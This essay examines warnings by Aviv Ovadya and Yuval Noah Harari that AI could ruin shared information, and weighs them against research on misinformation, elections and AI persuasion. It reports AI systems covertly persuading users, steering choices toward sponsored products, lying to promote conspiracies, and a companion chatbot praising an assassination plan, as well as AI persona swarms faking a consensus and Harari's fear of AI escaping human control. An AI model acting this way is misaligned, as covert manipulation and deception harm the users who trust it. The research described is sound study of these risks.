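# Could AI destroy the shared information that societies depend on, and cause their collapse?

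## The warnings of Aviv Ovadya and Yuval Noah Harari

Large societies depend on shared information, such as who won an election, what a banknote is worth or whether a disease is spreading. Since 2016 a number of writers have warned that artificial intelligence could ruin this information. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, makes it easy to fake evidence and impersonate people. Citizens might then believe many falsehoods or stop believing anything, and in the gravest versions of the warning, civilization could break down. The best-known of these writers are Aviv Ovadya, a technologist, and Yuval Noah Harari, a historian.

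Epistemic breakdown ("epistemic" means concerning knowledge) is the loss of a society's ability to establish and agree on facts well enough to act on them. Societal collapse is a large and lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself and meet basic needs. Collapse is much worse than the end of democracy, since many dictatorships collect taxes and supply water, but much less severe than human extinction. A country can also remain a democracy when its public debate is very poor. Writers on AI and information tend to shift between a worse debate, the end of democracy and collapse, often within a page, so it helps to check at each step which outcome their reasoning supports.

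### Ovadya's infocalypse

Ovadya studied at MIT and worked as an engineer at technology companies, including the question-and-answer site Quora. In 2016 he left that work to warn about misinformation, meaning false or misleading content of any origin. Warzel (2018) profiled him for BuzzFeed News in *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis*. A few weeks before that year's US presidential election, Ovadya gave a talk called "Infocalypse" to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. He was concerned more about incentives than AI. He argued that Facebook, Google and Twitter favoured whatever earned clicks, shares and advertising money, that misleading and polarizing material did well on those measures, and that nothing stopped people from exploiting this. Employees of the big platforms mostly ignored the talk, including a few at Facebook who later worked on the integrity of its news feed. After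 the election and the revelations about Russian advertisements and bots, his warning looked prescient.

His next warning was about AI. By February 2018, when the profile appeared, university researchers had made video of world leaders speaking words they never said, and hobbyists were putting celebrities' faces on pornographic actors. Such fakes are now called deepfakes, which are video, images or sound that AI has made or altered to seem real. Ovadya expected the tools to become trivially easy to use, and he gave names to the possible consequences.

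Phishing is a fraud in which a message from a supposed bank or colleague tricks someone into giving up money or a password. In automated laser phishing, software would scan a person's social media and write messages that seem to come from people they know. Con artists could always do this by hand, but Ovadya argued that automation would let anyone do it with little effort, so the fakes would arrive in bulk. If every piece of spam looked like a note from a real friend, he thought, people would stop reading their inbox.

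If the same happens to the news, the result is what Ovadya calls reality apathy, in which people stop trying to tell true from false because it has become too hard. He noted that this is already common where information is poor and people assume it is wrong. He worried that it would reach rich democracies, where citizens would stop following the news and know too little for self-government to work. Researchers have since begun to test this prediction.

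In diplomacy manipulation, someone fabricates a clip of, say, the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un declaring nuclear war, and an adversary retaliates in haste. The clip only has to convince a few officials for a few minutes, so it can be imperfect and the public doesn't have to see it. This scenario could lead to mass death in few steps, but it hardly counts as epistemic breakdown, because it could happen to a country with excellent newspapers and well-informed voters. It also assumes that the officials would act on a recording without checking it against radar, satellites or a telephone call.

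Ovadya used "polity simulation" to mean the faking of public opinion. Bots would write to legislators and ring their offices so convincingly that staff could not tell them from constituents. Warzel pointed to a crude precedent from the summer of 2017, when more than a million fake accounts flooded the comment system of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, obscuring genuine comments while it was deciding on net neutrality. In this scenario the government can no longer find out what citizens want, even though the citizens themselves may know what is true.

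Ovadya attached no probabilities to any of this. He and other researchers played through disaster scenarios like war games, and Warzel conceded that nobody could build a trustworthy model of the effects of unfinished technology. When Warzel asked Ovadya which warning signs he was watching for, Ovadya said he was not sure, and that many had already happened. His answer was honest, but it makes the warning hard to refute, because no particular event, or absence of one, would count against it.

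A few weeks later he made the case in his own words. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya (2018) asked which hurts civilization more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies". He left the question open, but warned that society was heading for an "infopocalypse" (he has used both spellings), which he defined as a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas, the system by which a society sorts true from false. He argued that representative government requires accountability, that accountability requires citizens to be able to tell what is true, and that technology is breaking down their means of doing so. People have to trust what is trustworthy and disregard what is disingenuous, and a flood of convincing fakes could make them fail at either.

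The essay offers four remedies:

- **Monitoring.** Researchers would track continuously what circulates online, with human fact-checkers to establish a baseline of truth. Ovadya had done a small version of this in 2016, when he used an off-the-shelf analytics tool and found that a significant proportion of the most popular news on online platforms was inaccurate or misleading.
- **Responsible research and design.** Boards would assess the social effects of AI research and platform technology, much as review boards in medicine vet new studies for ethics.
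- **Authenticity infrastructure.** Forgery detection might suffice at first. Before long, he expected, there would have to be a technical system to prove that a video came from a particular time and place, and platforms and browsers would have to show the proof in a way that affects what people believe.
- **Markets that reward reality.** Platforms would change what they promote, because sensational and divisive material still won the attention and the money. He also suggested media literacy and a fund to pay people who catch forgeries.

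The most interesting part of the list is the move from detecting forgeries to certifying genuine footage. A detector helps people reject fakes, but it does little for someone who has stopped believing real videos. A certificate at least gives that person a reason to believe them again.

Ovadya has since moved on to a wider problem. His biography from KGI, an institute at Georgetown University (*Aviv Ovadya*), lists the information ecosystem under his earlier work and introduces him as founder and chief executive of the AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, Ovadya (2023) explained that a lottery picks forty to eight hundred people who resemble the population. The organizers pay them for their time, often forty hours or more, and they question experts, argue with one another and recommend a policy. Busy voters may go by gut instinct,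 he wrote, whereas people with time and briefing materials may be harder for AI-assisted propaganda to manipulate. This looks like a partial answer to the reality apathy discussed in the 2018 essay. If most people cannot make the effort to find out what is true, a society can pay a representative few to do it for them, though the rest would still have to trust the result.

He has supported Meta and OpenAI in trying out such processes, and in *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that decisions about AI that affect all of society call for this kind of democratic governance. He also now warns of more dangers. The 2023 essay lists mass surveillance and AI-assisted biological attacks alongside deepfakes. In it, he fears both a future in which a few companies or authoritarian states control extremely powerful AI and one in which everybody has it without guardrails.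 The AI & Democracy Foundation's *About* page lists the concentration of power and "chaotic destabilization" together with the degradation of democracy.

### Harari's argument from language

Harari is a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In best-selling books such as *Sapiens*, he has argued that humans rule the planet because believing common stories lets them cooperate in very large numbers. On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, he applied this idea to AI in an essay for *The Economist*. He set out the argument at greater length in a talk that spring, *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (Harari, 2023).

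Harari began by dismissing the robots of *The Terminator*. AI needs neither a body nor consciousness to threaten civilization, he said, because it has language. People created human rights, which are not in anyone's DNA, by telling stories and writing laws. Gods came from legends and scriptures. Money has value because bankers and finance ministers tell a story about it that others accept, and more than 90% of it is just electronic data. Harari therefore calls language the operating system of every human culture. In his judgment, AI now handles language better than the average person, so it can write the laws, scriptures and financial schemes that hold societies together or pull them apart.

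Very few of the many people who have written scriptures have founded religions, though, so Harari needs to explain why anyone would believe what a machine writes. His main reason is fake intimacy. Social media companies fought over people's attention, but chatbots can also win their affection, and a close friend changes minds in a way that an article seldom does. A chatbot can do this without having feelings of its own. Harari's example in 2023 was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, said so publicly and lost his job. Harari thought Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, but found it remarkable that he would risk a lucrative career for a program.

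He added another case a year later in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (2024), an essay for *The New York Times*. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, a chatbot girlfriend from the app Replika, and when he told it of his plan, it replied with praise. Harari concedes that the plan was Chail's own and that Chail apparently already had mental difficulties. The engineer's case and Chail's show that a person's attachment to a chatbot can be real, but two people are too few to show how an electorate would behave, and Harari does not offer them as proof of that.

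Harari also sees danger in the scale of AI's output and the convenience of using it. In a passage of the *Economist* essay quoted by Econlib, an economics site, he invited readers to imagine the 2024 US presidential race with AI producing political content, fake news stories and scriptures for new cults (researchers later found little sign that AI decided that vote). In the talk, he predicted that many people would come to rely on one AI adviser as an oracle and stop consulting newspapers or search engines, which would give enormous power to whoever controls the oracle.

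Harari argues that people always see reality through a culture, and that until now other humans made that culture. Unlike a printing press, which can only copy books, AI can produce new ideas, at first by imitating human work and later less so. Within some years, he says, people might be living inside "the dreams and fantasies of an alien intelligence". He cites Plato's prisoners, who take shadows on a cave wall for the world, and the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything. Harari warns that a "curtain of illusions" could come down over humankind without anyone knowing it was there. He calls this the end of history, meaning the end of its human-dominated part rather than human extinction.

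Harari's fear of a shared curtain is hard to reconcile with his fear of fragmentation. If everybody lived behind the same curtain, they would agree completely, though on false beliefs, and could go on building roads and paying taxes. But as evidence that the process has begun, he argues that social media algorithms, which he regards as very primitive AI, have helped to divide Americans so deeply that they cannot agree on who won an election or whether vaccines work. The two dangers correspond roughly to the halves of Ovadya's question, and they may have different consequences.

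In 2023 Harari wanted AI tools to be tested before release, as medicines are. He called for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for AI and a ban on releasing any more revolutionary tools until they are shown to be safe, though research could continue in the laboratory. He disagreed that this would make democracies fall behind dictatorships. Democracy, he argued, is a conversation among many people about what to do, and if unregulated AI disrupts that conversation, a dictatorship can contain the chaos more easily than an open society can. Citizens who can no longer deliberate also cannot agree on how to regulate AI, so they have to act before the damage is done. A commentator at Econlib shared some of Harari's fear but rejected his proposal, arguing that a state in control of AI is more likely to use it against disobedient citizens than to protect them.

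### Truth and order in *Nexus*

Harari's 2024 book *Nexus*, a history of information networks, gives the argument the theory of information that the essay lacked. He argues against what he calls the naive view of information, which he considers common in Silicon Valley. On this view information is basically truth, so more of it brings more knowledge, and the remedy for lies is more information. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, Harari objects that truth takes more work to produce than fiction. To write an accurate account of the Roman Empire, a scholar spends ten years learning Latin, Greek and how to read inscriptions, and must still ask whether a given inscription by Augustus was propaganda. Anyone can write a fictional account in an afternoon. Truth is also complicated and often painful, while a story can be as simple and flattering as its author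 likes. In an open contest, he argues, the version that is easier to produce, simpler and more pleasing wins. Truth does better only where a society pays for institutions that look for it, such as universities, newspapers and courts.

This explains why generative AI might matter even if no single fake is very persuasive. It makes fiction, which was already easy to produce, even easier, and so gives the institutions that check claims more work. But the argument depends on whether AI reduces the effort of producing fiction more than the effort of establishing the truth, which is an open question. An AI system that reads Latin inscriptions and checks sources would also reduce the historian's work.

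The other half of Harari's theory concerns order. A network of people needs some truth, since those who ignore reality altogether will fail, but its members must also work together, and a shared story helps them do that more than a set of facts does. To build an atom bomb, for example, a physicist has to get the physics right, but she also needs miners, engineers and farmers. Millions of people cooperate on such a project because of an ideology or a religion, whose factual accuracy hardly matters. Harari concludes that order usually counts for more than truth. Billions of portraits of Jesus, none of them an authentic likeness, have helped bind Christians together for centuries. This is an odd premise for someone who warns about falsehood, and critics can easily object that societies have always run on fictions. The dangers his theory identifies are the loss of a common story and a story so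 far from reality that the society acting on it makes ruinous mistakes.

Those mistakes are why societies need what Harari calls self-correcting mechanisms, institutions that can find and undo the errors of the people in charge. Elections are one, but dictators hold elections too, so independent courts and a free press are also needed. He describes a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one hub, and a democracy as a network in which many people and organizations decide things for themselves. The clearest case of collapse through bad information in his account is the Soviet Union, which failed because it had too much central control. Officials at the centre could not process the information they received, nobody could correct their bad decisions, and the economy declined until the state fell. Fragmentation is the opposite danger. Harari says democracy has to find a path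 between dictatorship and anarchy, and that it needs citizens who see each other as rivals, not enemies. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in Philosophy Now, reports that the book calls the newer threat to democracy "digital anarchy".

The *New York Times* essay, which draws on the book, adds a historical argument. Before modern times, democracy existed only in city-states and small tribes, because no technology allowed millions of people to hold a conversation. Newspapers, the telegraph and radio made large democracies feasible, so any big change in information technology is likely to shake them. A citizen who argues about abortion or climate change with a bot that passes as a person wastes the effort, since he cannot change its mind, and he reveals things about himself that help it to sway him. Harari proposes a ban on "counterfeit humans", which would let AI systems join a conversation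 if they identified themselves but would not stop humans from lying. He regards freedom of speech as a right of humans, not bots. The ban is narrower than his 2023 proposal to test AI as drugs are tested, though he had already called then for AI to disclose what it is.

### From disinformation to agents

Harari had been saying since at least 2024 that AI is an agent and not a tool because, unlike an atom bomb, it can choose its target. That year he still called existing AI a narrow sort of idiot, and he expected it to gain power inside banks, armies and ministries as a bureaucrat does. By 2026 the theme of AI as an agent had largely displaced disinformation (misinformation that people spread to deceive) in his warnings.

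In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein and Harari, 2026), an interview from May, Harari still describes algorithms that learned that hate and fear were the easiest way to keep people engaged. He also observes that people who read conspiracy theories all day do not trust governments, journalists or scientists, but do trust the algorithm that chooses what they read, so trust has moved from humans to machines more than it has vanished. He now sees a larger danger in AI systems developing goals of their own and coming to run systems that no human understands. His main example is finance, where people might end up like horses at a market, who can watch a coin change hands but have no idea what money is. He asks for a law that would deny AI legal personhood, so that it could not open bank accounts, run companies or give money to politicians on its own.

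Ezra Klein, the interviewer, raised the most hopeful point against Harari's view: AI systems tend to converge on similar and fairly reasonable answers, and might pull a divided public back together. Harari granted that there is a chance of this. He said disregarding truth causes developers serious problems, because it is hard to train a system to lie about Russian democracy and nothing else. A regime could make an AI lie about a few subjects, but if it tried this with too many, it would get a very poor AI. This concession matters because it gives truth, which Harari considers harder to produce than fiction, an advantage it did not have in *Nexus*. But he answered that AI will tell us the truth about many things while also creating new systems too complicated for us to follow.

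Harari was blunter in the autumn. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Chilean news report of 1 September, says he told the editor of *The Economist* that the world could have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. According to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he told a London audience on 5 October that there is no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and urged developers not to race to superintelligence. He still remarked that people with the best information technology in history "can no longer agree". But a society could lose control of its machines even if its citizens agreed about every fact, so evidence for his newer fear of losing control doesn't support his older one about shared information.

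### The argument in four premises

Put together from both authors, the argument about shared information runs as follows.

1. AI makes convincing falsehoods and fake people cheap.
2. Either many people then come to believe falsehoods,
3. or many people stop believing true information.
4. A society that loses its shared information in either way cannot coordinate, and may collapse.

The argument requires only mass belief in falsehoods or mass disbelief in truths, so disproving one of them does not refute it. The claim that collapse would follow needs separate support, and both Ovadya and Harari claim less about this than their most famous sentences suggest. Ovadya's 2018 essay begins and ends with civilization, but in between he argues that representative government is under threat, and he told Warzel that functional democracy would become unstable. Harari told his audience in 2023 that AI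 "could destroy our civilization", but his reasoning led only to the end of public conversation and therefore of democracy. He expected authoritarian governments to contain the resulting chaos, which implies that somebody would still be governing. He comes closest to predicting collapse in his 2024 interview on *Nexus*, where he warns that a country without a national community will fall into tribal anarchy, but he says little there about how a modern state would get from bitter disagreement to that point.

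## Whether AI can make people believe falsehoods on a large scale

However easy they are to produce, falsehoods do no harm until people see and believe them. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that generative AI would have little effect on how much misinformation people see or believe. They called three common fears overblown: that AI would produce more misinformation, more convincing misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each reader.

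### Demand, attention and reach

On quantity, they argue that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads, and it is free, while good journalism is often paywalled. Yet the average user consumes very little of it. Most is consumed by a small, very active group, typically strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, who can already find as much as they want. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country but are more popular in more corrupt ones, which also suggests that demand is the limit. And because people's attention is finite, an extra million false articles would mostly add to those that already go unread.

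On quality, they point out that Photoshop has allowed convincing forgeries for decades, and that people who spread misinformation often don't bother with them because a crude picture that fits the story is good enough. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved fakes, and journalists can use AI too.

AI makes it cheap to personalize a message for a single voter, but getting it to that voter costs as much as before. Political advertisers who target narrow groups have achieved small effects at best. The three researchers added that language models held no direct information about their users, but ChatGPT can now remember where a user works and take it into account when the user asks whom to vote for, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Still, tailoring seems to matter less than people feared.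 *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that microtargeted messages persuade much better than a single generic one.

Simon and his co-authors drew mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, and they could not rule out larger harm elsewhere. In a footnote, they also set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. Harari relies most on this mechanism, so their paper leaves his fear of fake intimacy largely unaddressed.

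### How much more appealing falsehood would have to become

Their most striking claim is that the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance. They take it from *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022), which simulated 1,000 people reading the news. In the basic version, 5% of the news is false, and people accept 60% of the reliable items they see and 30% of the false ones, roughly as in experiments. The society's score is the percentage of all news that is reliable and accepted, minus the percentage that is false and accepted, or 57 − 1.5 = 55.5.

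Suppose AI makes reliable news slightly more convincing, so that people accept 61% of it instead of 60%. The score rises by 0.95. Only 5% of the news is false, so acceptance of false news has to rise by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 percentage points, from 30% to 49%, to cancel this gain. In general, if *p* is the false share of the news, a one-point rise in acceptance of reliable news is cancelled by a rise of (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* points in acceptance of false news.

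| False share of the news | Rise in acceptance of falsehoods that cancels a one-point rise for reliable news |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 points |
| 5% | 19 points |
| 10% | 9 points |
| 20% | 4 points |

The top two rows, rounded, give the range of 20 to 100. The figures are percentage points, not rates of growth. Measured as growth from where each started, the ratios double to 38 and 198, because people begin twice as willing to accept true news as false. And a rise of 99 points is impossible from a base of 30%, so at a 1% share even universal belief in every falsehood would not cancel the gain. (Acerbi and his co-authors also report that one extra point of acceptance for reliable news does as much good as ending all belief in misinformation. By their formula it takes about 1.6 points at a 5% share, which hardly affects their conclusion.)

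The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that reliable news gains something from AI. Simon and Altay, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, have since become less confident of this. In *Generative AI and elections*, they assume that cheap, high-quality content helps producers of misinformation more than newsrooms, which have reputations to lose. If reliable news gains nothing, the ratio is irrelevant. Even so, the damage in the model would be slight. If people became twice as ready to accept falsehoods, the score would fall only from 55.5 to 54, because so little of the simulated society's news is false.

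A flood of AI content might change that share, and the table shows how fast the protection weakens as the share grows. Acerbi and his co-authors also tried a version of the model in which accepting misinformation makes it more common. Misinformation took over only when this feedback was about a hundred times stronger than the same feedback for reliable news. Their estimates of the present share are low (0.7% to 6% of online news in the United States, 4% to 5% in France, about 1% in Germany), but these figures count unreliable news sites and leave out group chats, memes and people's own posts. The model also treats all items as equally important. The researchers reply that for every damaging falsehood there is a truth equally worth knowing. That may be true, but a voter who is wrongly told on election day that the polling station has closed needs to hear the correction before voting ends.

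### The elections of 2024 and 2026

More than sixty countries voted in 2024, when good image and voice generators were available to anyone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases WIRED magazine had collected of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They judged whether each maker meant to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive items would have cost to make without AI.

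In 39 cases they found no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate, for example, had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Another four cases were financial scams using politicians' faces, which leaves 35 pieces of political deception. A video editor or voice actor could have made any of the deceptive items without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Cheap fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut footage, were seven times as common as deepfakes in one collection of US election misinformation, and over twenty times as common in Bangladesh.

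The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. A street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI altered election results. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

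These findings have gaps. A commenter on Kapoor and Narayanan's website, who contributes to WIRED, objected that the database contains only content that somebody recognized as AI-made, so it may be missing the best fakes. The cost comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a few hundred dollars is trivial for one fake but not for each of a hundred thousand, and the pessimists fear mass production. Simon and Altay themselves describe the evidence as thin in some respects.

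Researchers also disagree about why there were few deceptive deepfakes in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that fakes are hard to distribute and that partisans already have plenty of falsehoods to choose from. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) instead argues that political consultants and influencers are cautious. They make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deception could damage their reputations or lead to legal action. If this explanation is right, the small number of deceptive deepfakes is less reassuring, because a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from either consequence.

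By the 2026 US midterms, campaigns were experimenting with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, mostly to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Campaign spending on such tools, or on AI-made advertisements, is evidence of how useful campaigns expected them to be, but not of whether they changed any voter's opinion. Two weeks after the vote, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. An effect of a point or two would be very hard to see in election results, so this lack of evidence counts much more against large AI-induced shifts in opinion than against small ones.

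### What changed after 2023

The 2023 paper also relied on a general claim that persuasion is difficult, which experiments have since weakened. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had British adults discuss politics with language models for about nine minutes on average. More than 42,000 people took part, and their views moved by around 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. A study in *Nature* tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The effects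 in Canada and Poland were larger.

None of this showed that AI could persuade people better than a skilled human could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested that in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers moved ratings by 6.9 points, and the AI systems by 5.9 points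 more. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems won by writing more in less time. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since trained against it. This suggests that its advantage came more from being able to produce a relevant fact for every objection than from eloquence.

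Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. A change of opinion does not reliably lead to action, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by much the same team, found that AI conversations can have sizable effects on political behaviour, but that the conversations that change attitudes most are not necessarily the ones that change behaviour.

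Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts these results but now objects instead that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, when the cost of reaching people is included. Campaigns would welcome a saving of a quarter to a half, but AI has reduced the cost of writing the messages by far more.

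### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Nearly all these experiments paid people to consider an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, a finer measure, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, so the open conversation had about ten times the effect.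 Some of the gap may be due to timing, since the effects of a conversation fade.

The result weakens one part of the 2023 argument and supports the other. Persuading someone is not especially difficult if they will discuss a subject with a well-informed AI for several minutes. Reaching people is still difficult, even for a chatbot they already use, because it has no opening to argue about the minimum wage with a user who never mentions it. Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate.

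The result is also evidence against the simplest version of Harari's fear, in which a chatbot that people use every day gradually changes their politics without their noticing. But the chatbot in the experiment was not designed to make anyone love it. A companion chatbot like Chail's can also bring up a subject without being asked. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with companion chatbots, and doing so ethically would be hard.

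Another finding complicates his proposal to ban counterfeit humans. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated harmless questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. If the same holds in politics, a label would let people choose to stop talking to a bot but would not protect those who continued. A short lesson might protect people better than a label. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that one such lesson gave people some protection.

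Covert influence does work where people have no firm opinion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often as when they used a traditional search engine. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent that favoured one of two defensible methods, chosen by coin flip. The analysts used the favoured method 86% of the time, and most of them later gave the agent's arguments as their own reasons. These results support Harari's worry about AI as an oracle better than his worry about intimacy. People may resist a chatbot that attacks their opinions but adopt its view on the many questions they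 had not thought about, including obscure political ones.

### Persuasive and false

A society could benefit from persuasive AI if truth had an advantage in these conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Their 2026 experiments suggest why listeners were persuaded anyway. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the proportion of the persuader's claims that were false.

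The same ability can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and two colleagues showed in 2024 that a conversation with an AI lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory for at least two months. The AI used specific evidence to answer each person's own reasons for believing it. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a lasting reduction in particularly old and stubborn beliefs. These results count against the view, sometimes held by both sceptics and pessimists, that facts cannot change the minds of committed believers.

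Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether AI could also promote conspiracy theories. They asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with an AI, which was told to argue either for or against it. When the AI was allowed to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Debunking greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, whereas promoting the conspiracy had little effect on them.

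Whether AI makes public beliefs more or less accurate depends heavily on who instructs it. The companies behind the most popular chatbots have commercial and legal reasons to keep them broadly accurate, and most people who discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI will use one of these chatbots. A propagandist can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, but then has to find an audience for it.

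### Faking a consensus

That need for an audience is the sceptics' best remaining argument, but *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues, offers a serious reply. It describes large groups of AI personas, each with its own history and style, that join online communities and coordinate with one another. A single bot with a false story has to compete for attention, but a thousand personas can like, repeat and mildly dispute one another's posts until the story looks popular. A platform that promotes popular posts will then show it to real users for free. The personas do not need to argue well, because people treat what others around them seem to believe as evidence. Ovadya's polity simulation used the same trick on legislators, while these swarms use it to mislead the public about what other people believe.

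This would avoid the objection about advertising costs, and the 2023 model doesn't account for it well because it assumes that each person judges each news item alone. The finding that most people rely on a few established outlets remains a stronger objection, unless journalists start to report the fake consensus as public opinion. The parts of the scheme exist. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public, a use that received only a footnote in 2023. But there is no measurement of a swarm changing what a population believes. A swarm also has to get thousands of accounts past a platform's checks and keep them there, and the more closely the accounts coordinate, the easier it is for the platform to spot the pattern.

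## Whether fakes can make people stop believing true information

AI fakes might do harm even if they fool nobody, because people who know that any recording could be fake may stop trusting genuine ones. A society would then lose shared information. This danger does not depend on fakes persuading voters, so the shortage of successful deepfakes in the 2024 elections is little evidence against it.

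### When doubt is rational

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) explains how sensible people could stop believing true information. Banks, courts and newspapers have long relied on familiar voices and official-looking documents because these were hard to fake. Once anyone can fake them easily, they prove little, and it becomes rational to discount digital evidence in general. Every institution then has to spend more on finding out what happened, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax".

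In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues and then transferred large sums to fraudsters, who had faked the meeting using public recordings. To prevent this, a company has to confirm large payments through a second channel, which also delays legitimate ones. AI-made receipts have had a similar effect on expense claims, because a quick look at a receipt no longer shows whether it is real.

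As a hypothetical example, suppose a viewer thinks an event has a 10% chance of having happened, or odds of 1 to 9. If a video of it is 100 times more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't, seeing the video raises the odds to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. If easier forgery cuts that ratio to 2, the odds rise only to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Now suppose an outlet that checks its footage vouches for the video, and is 50 times more likely to do so if the event happened. The combined ratio is 2 × 50 = 100, and the probability returns to 92%. But a viewer who thinks the outlet would vouch for a fake just as readily stays at 18%.

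At that point better fakes could do little more damage. Even if forgeries became perfect and the ratio fell from 2 to 1, the viewer's estimate would drop only from 18% to 10%. An outlet she trusts can raise it to 92%. The argument therefore depends more on trust in sources than on the quality of fakes. A viewer who stays at 18% about something that really happened has not reasoned badly, so lessons in critical thinking would not help her much.

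Someone who discounts unverified video has not given up on finding the truth, and has more reason than before to find a reliable newspaper. Ovadya's term "reality apathy" describes people who stop looking. Evidence that people doubt what they see therefore doesn't by itself show that they are apathetic.

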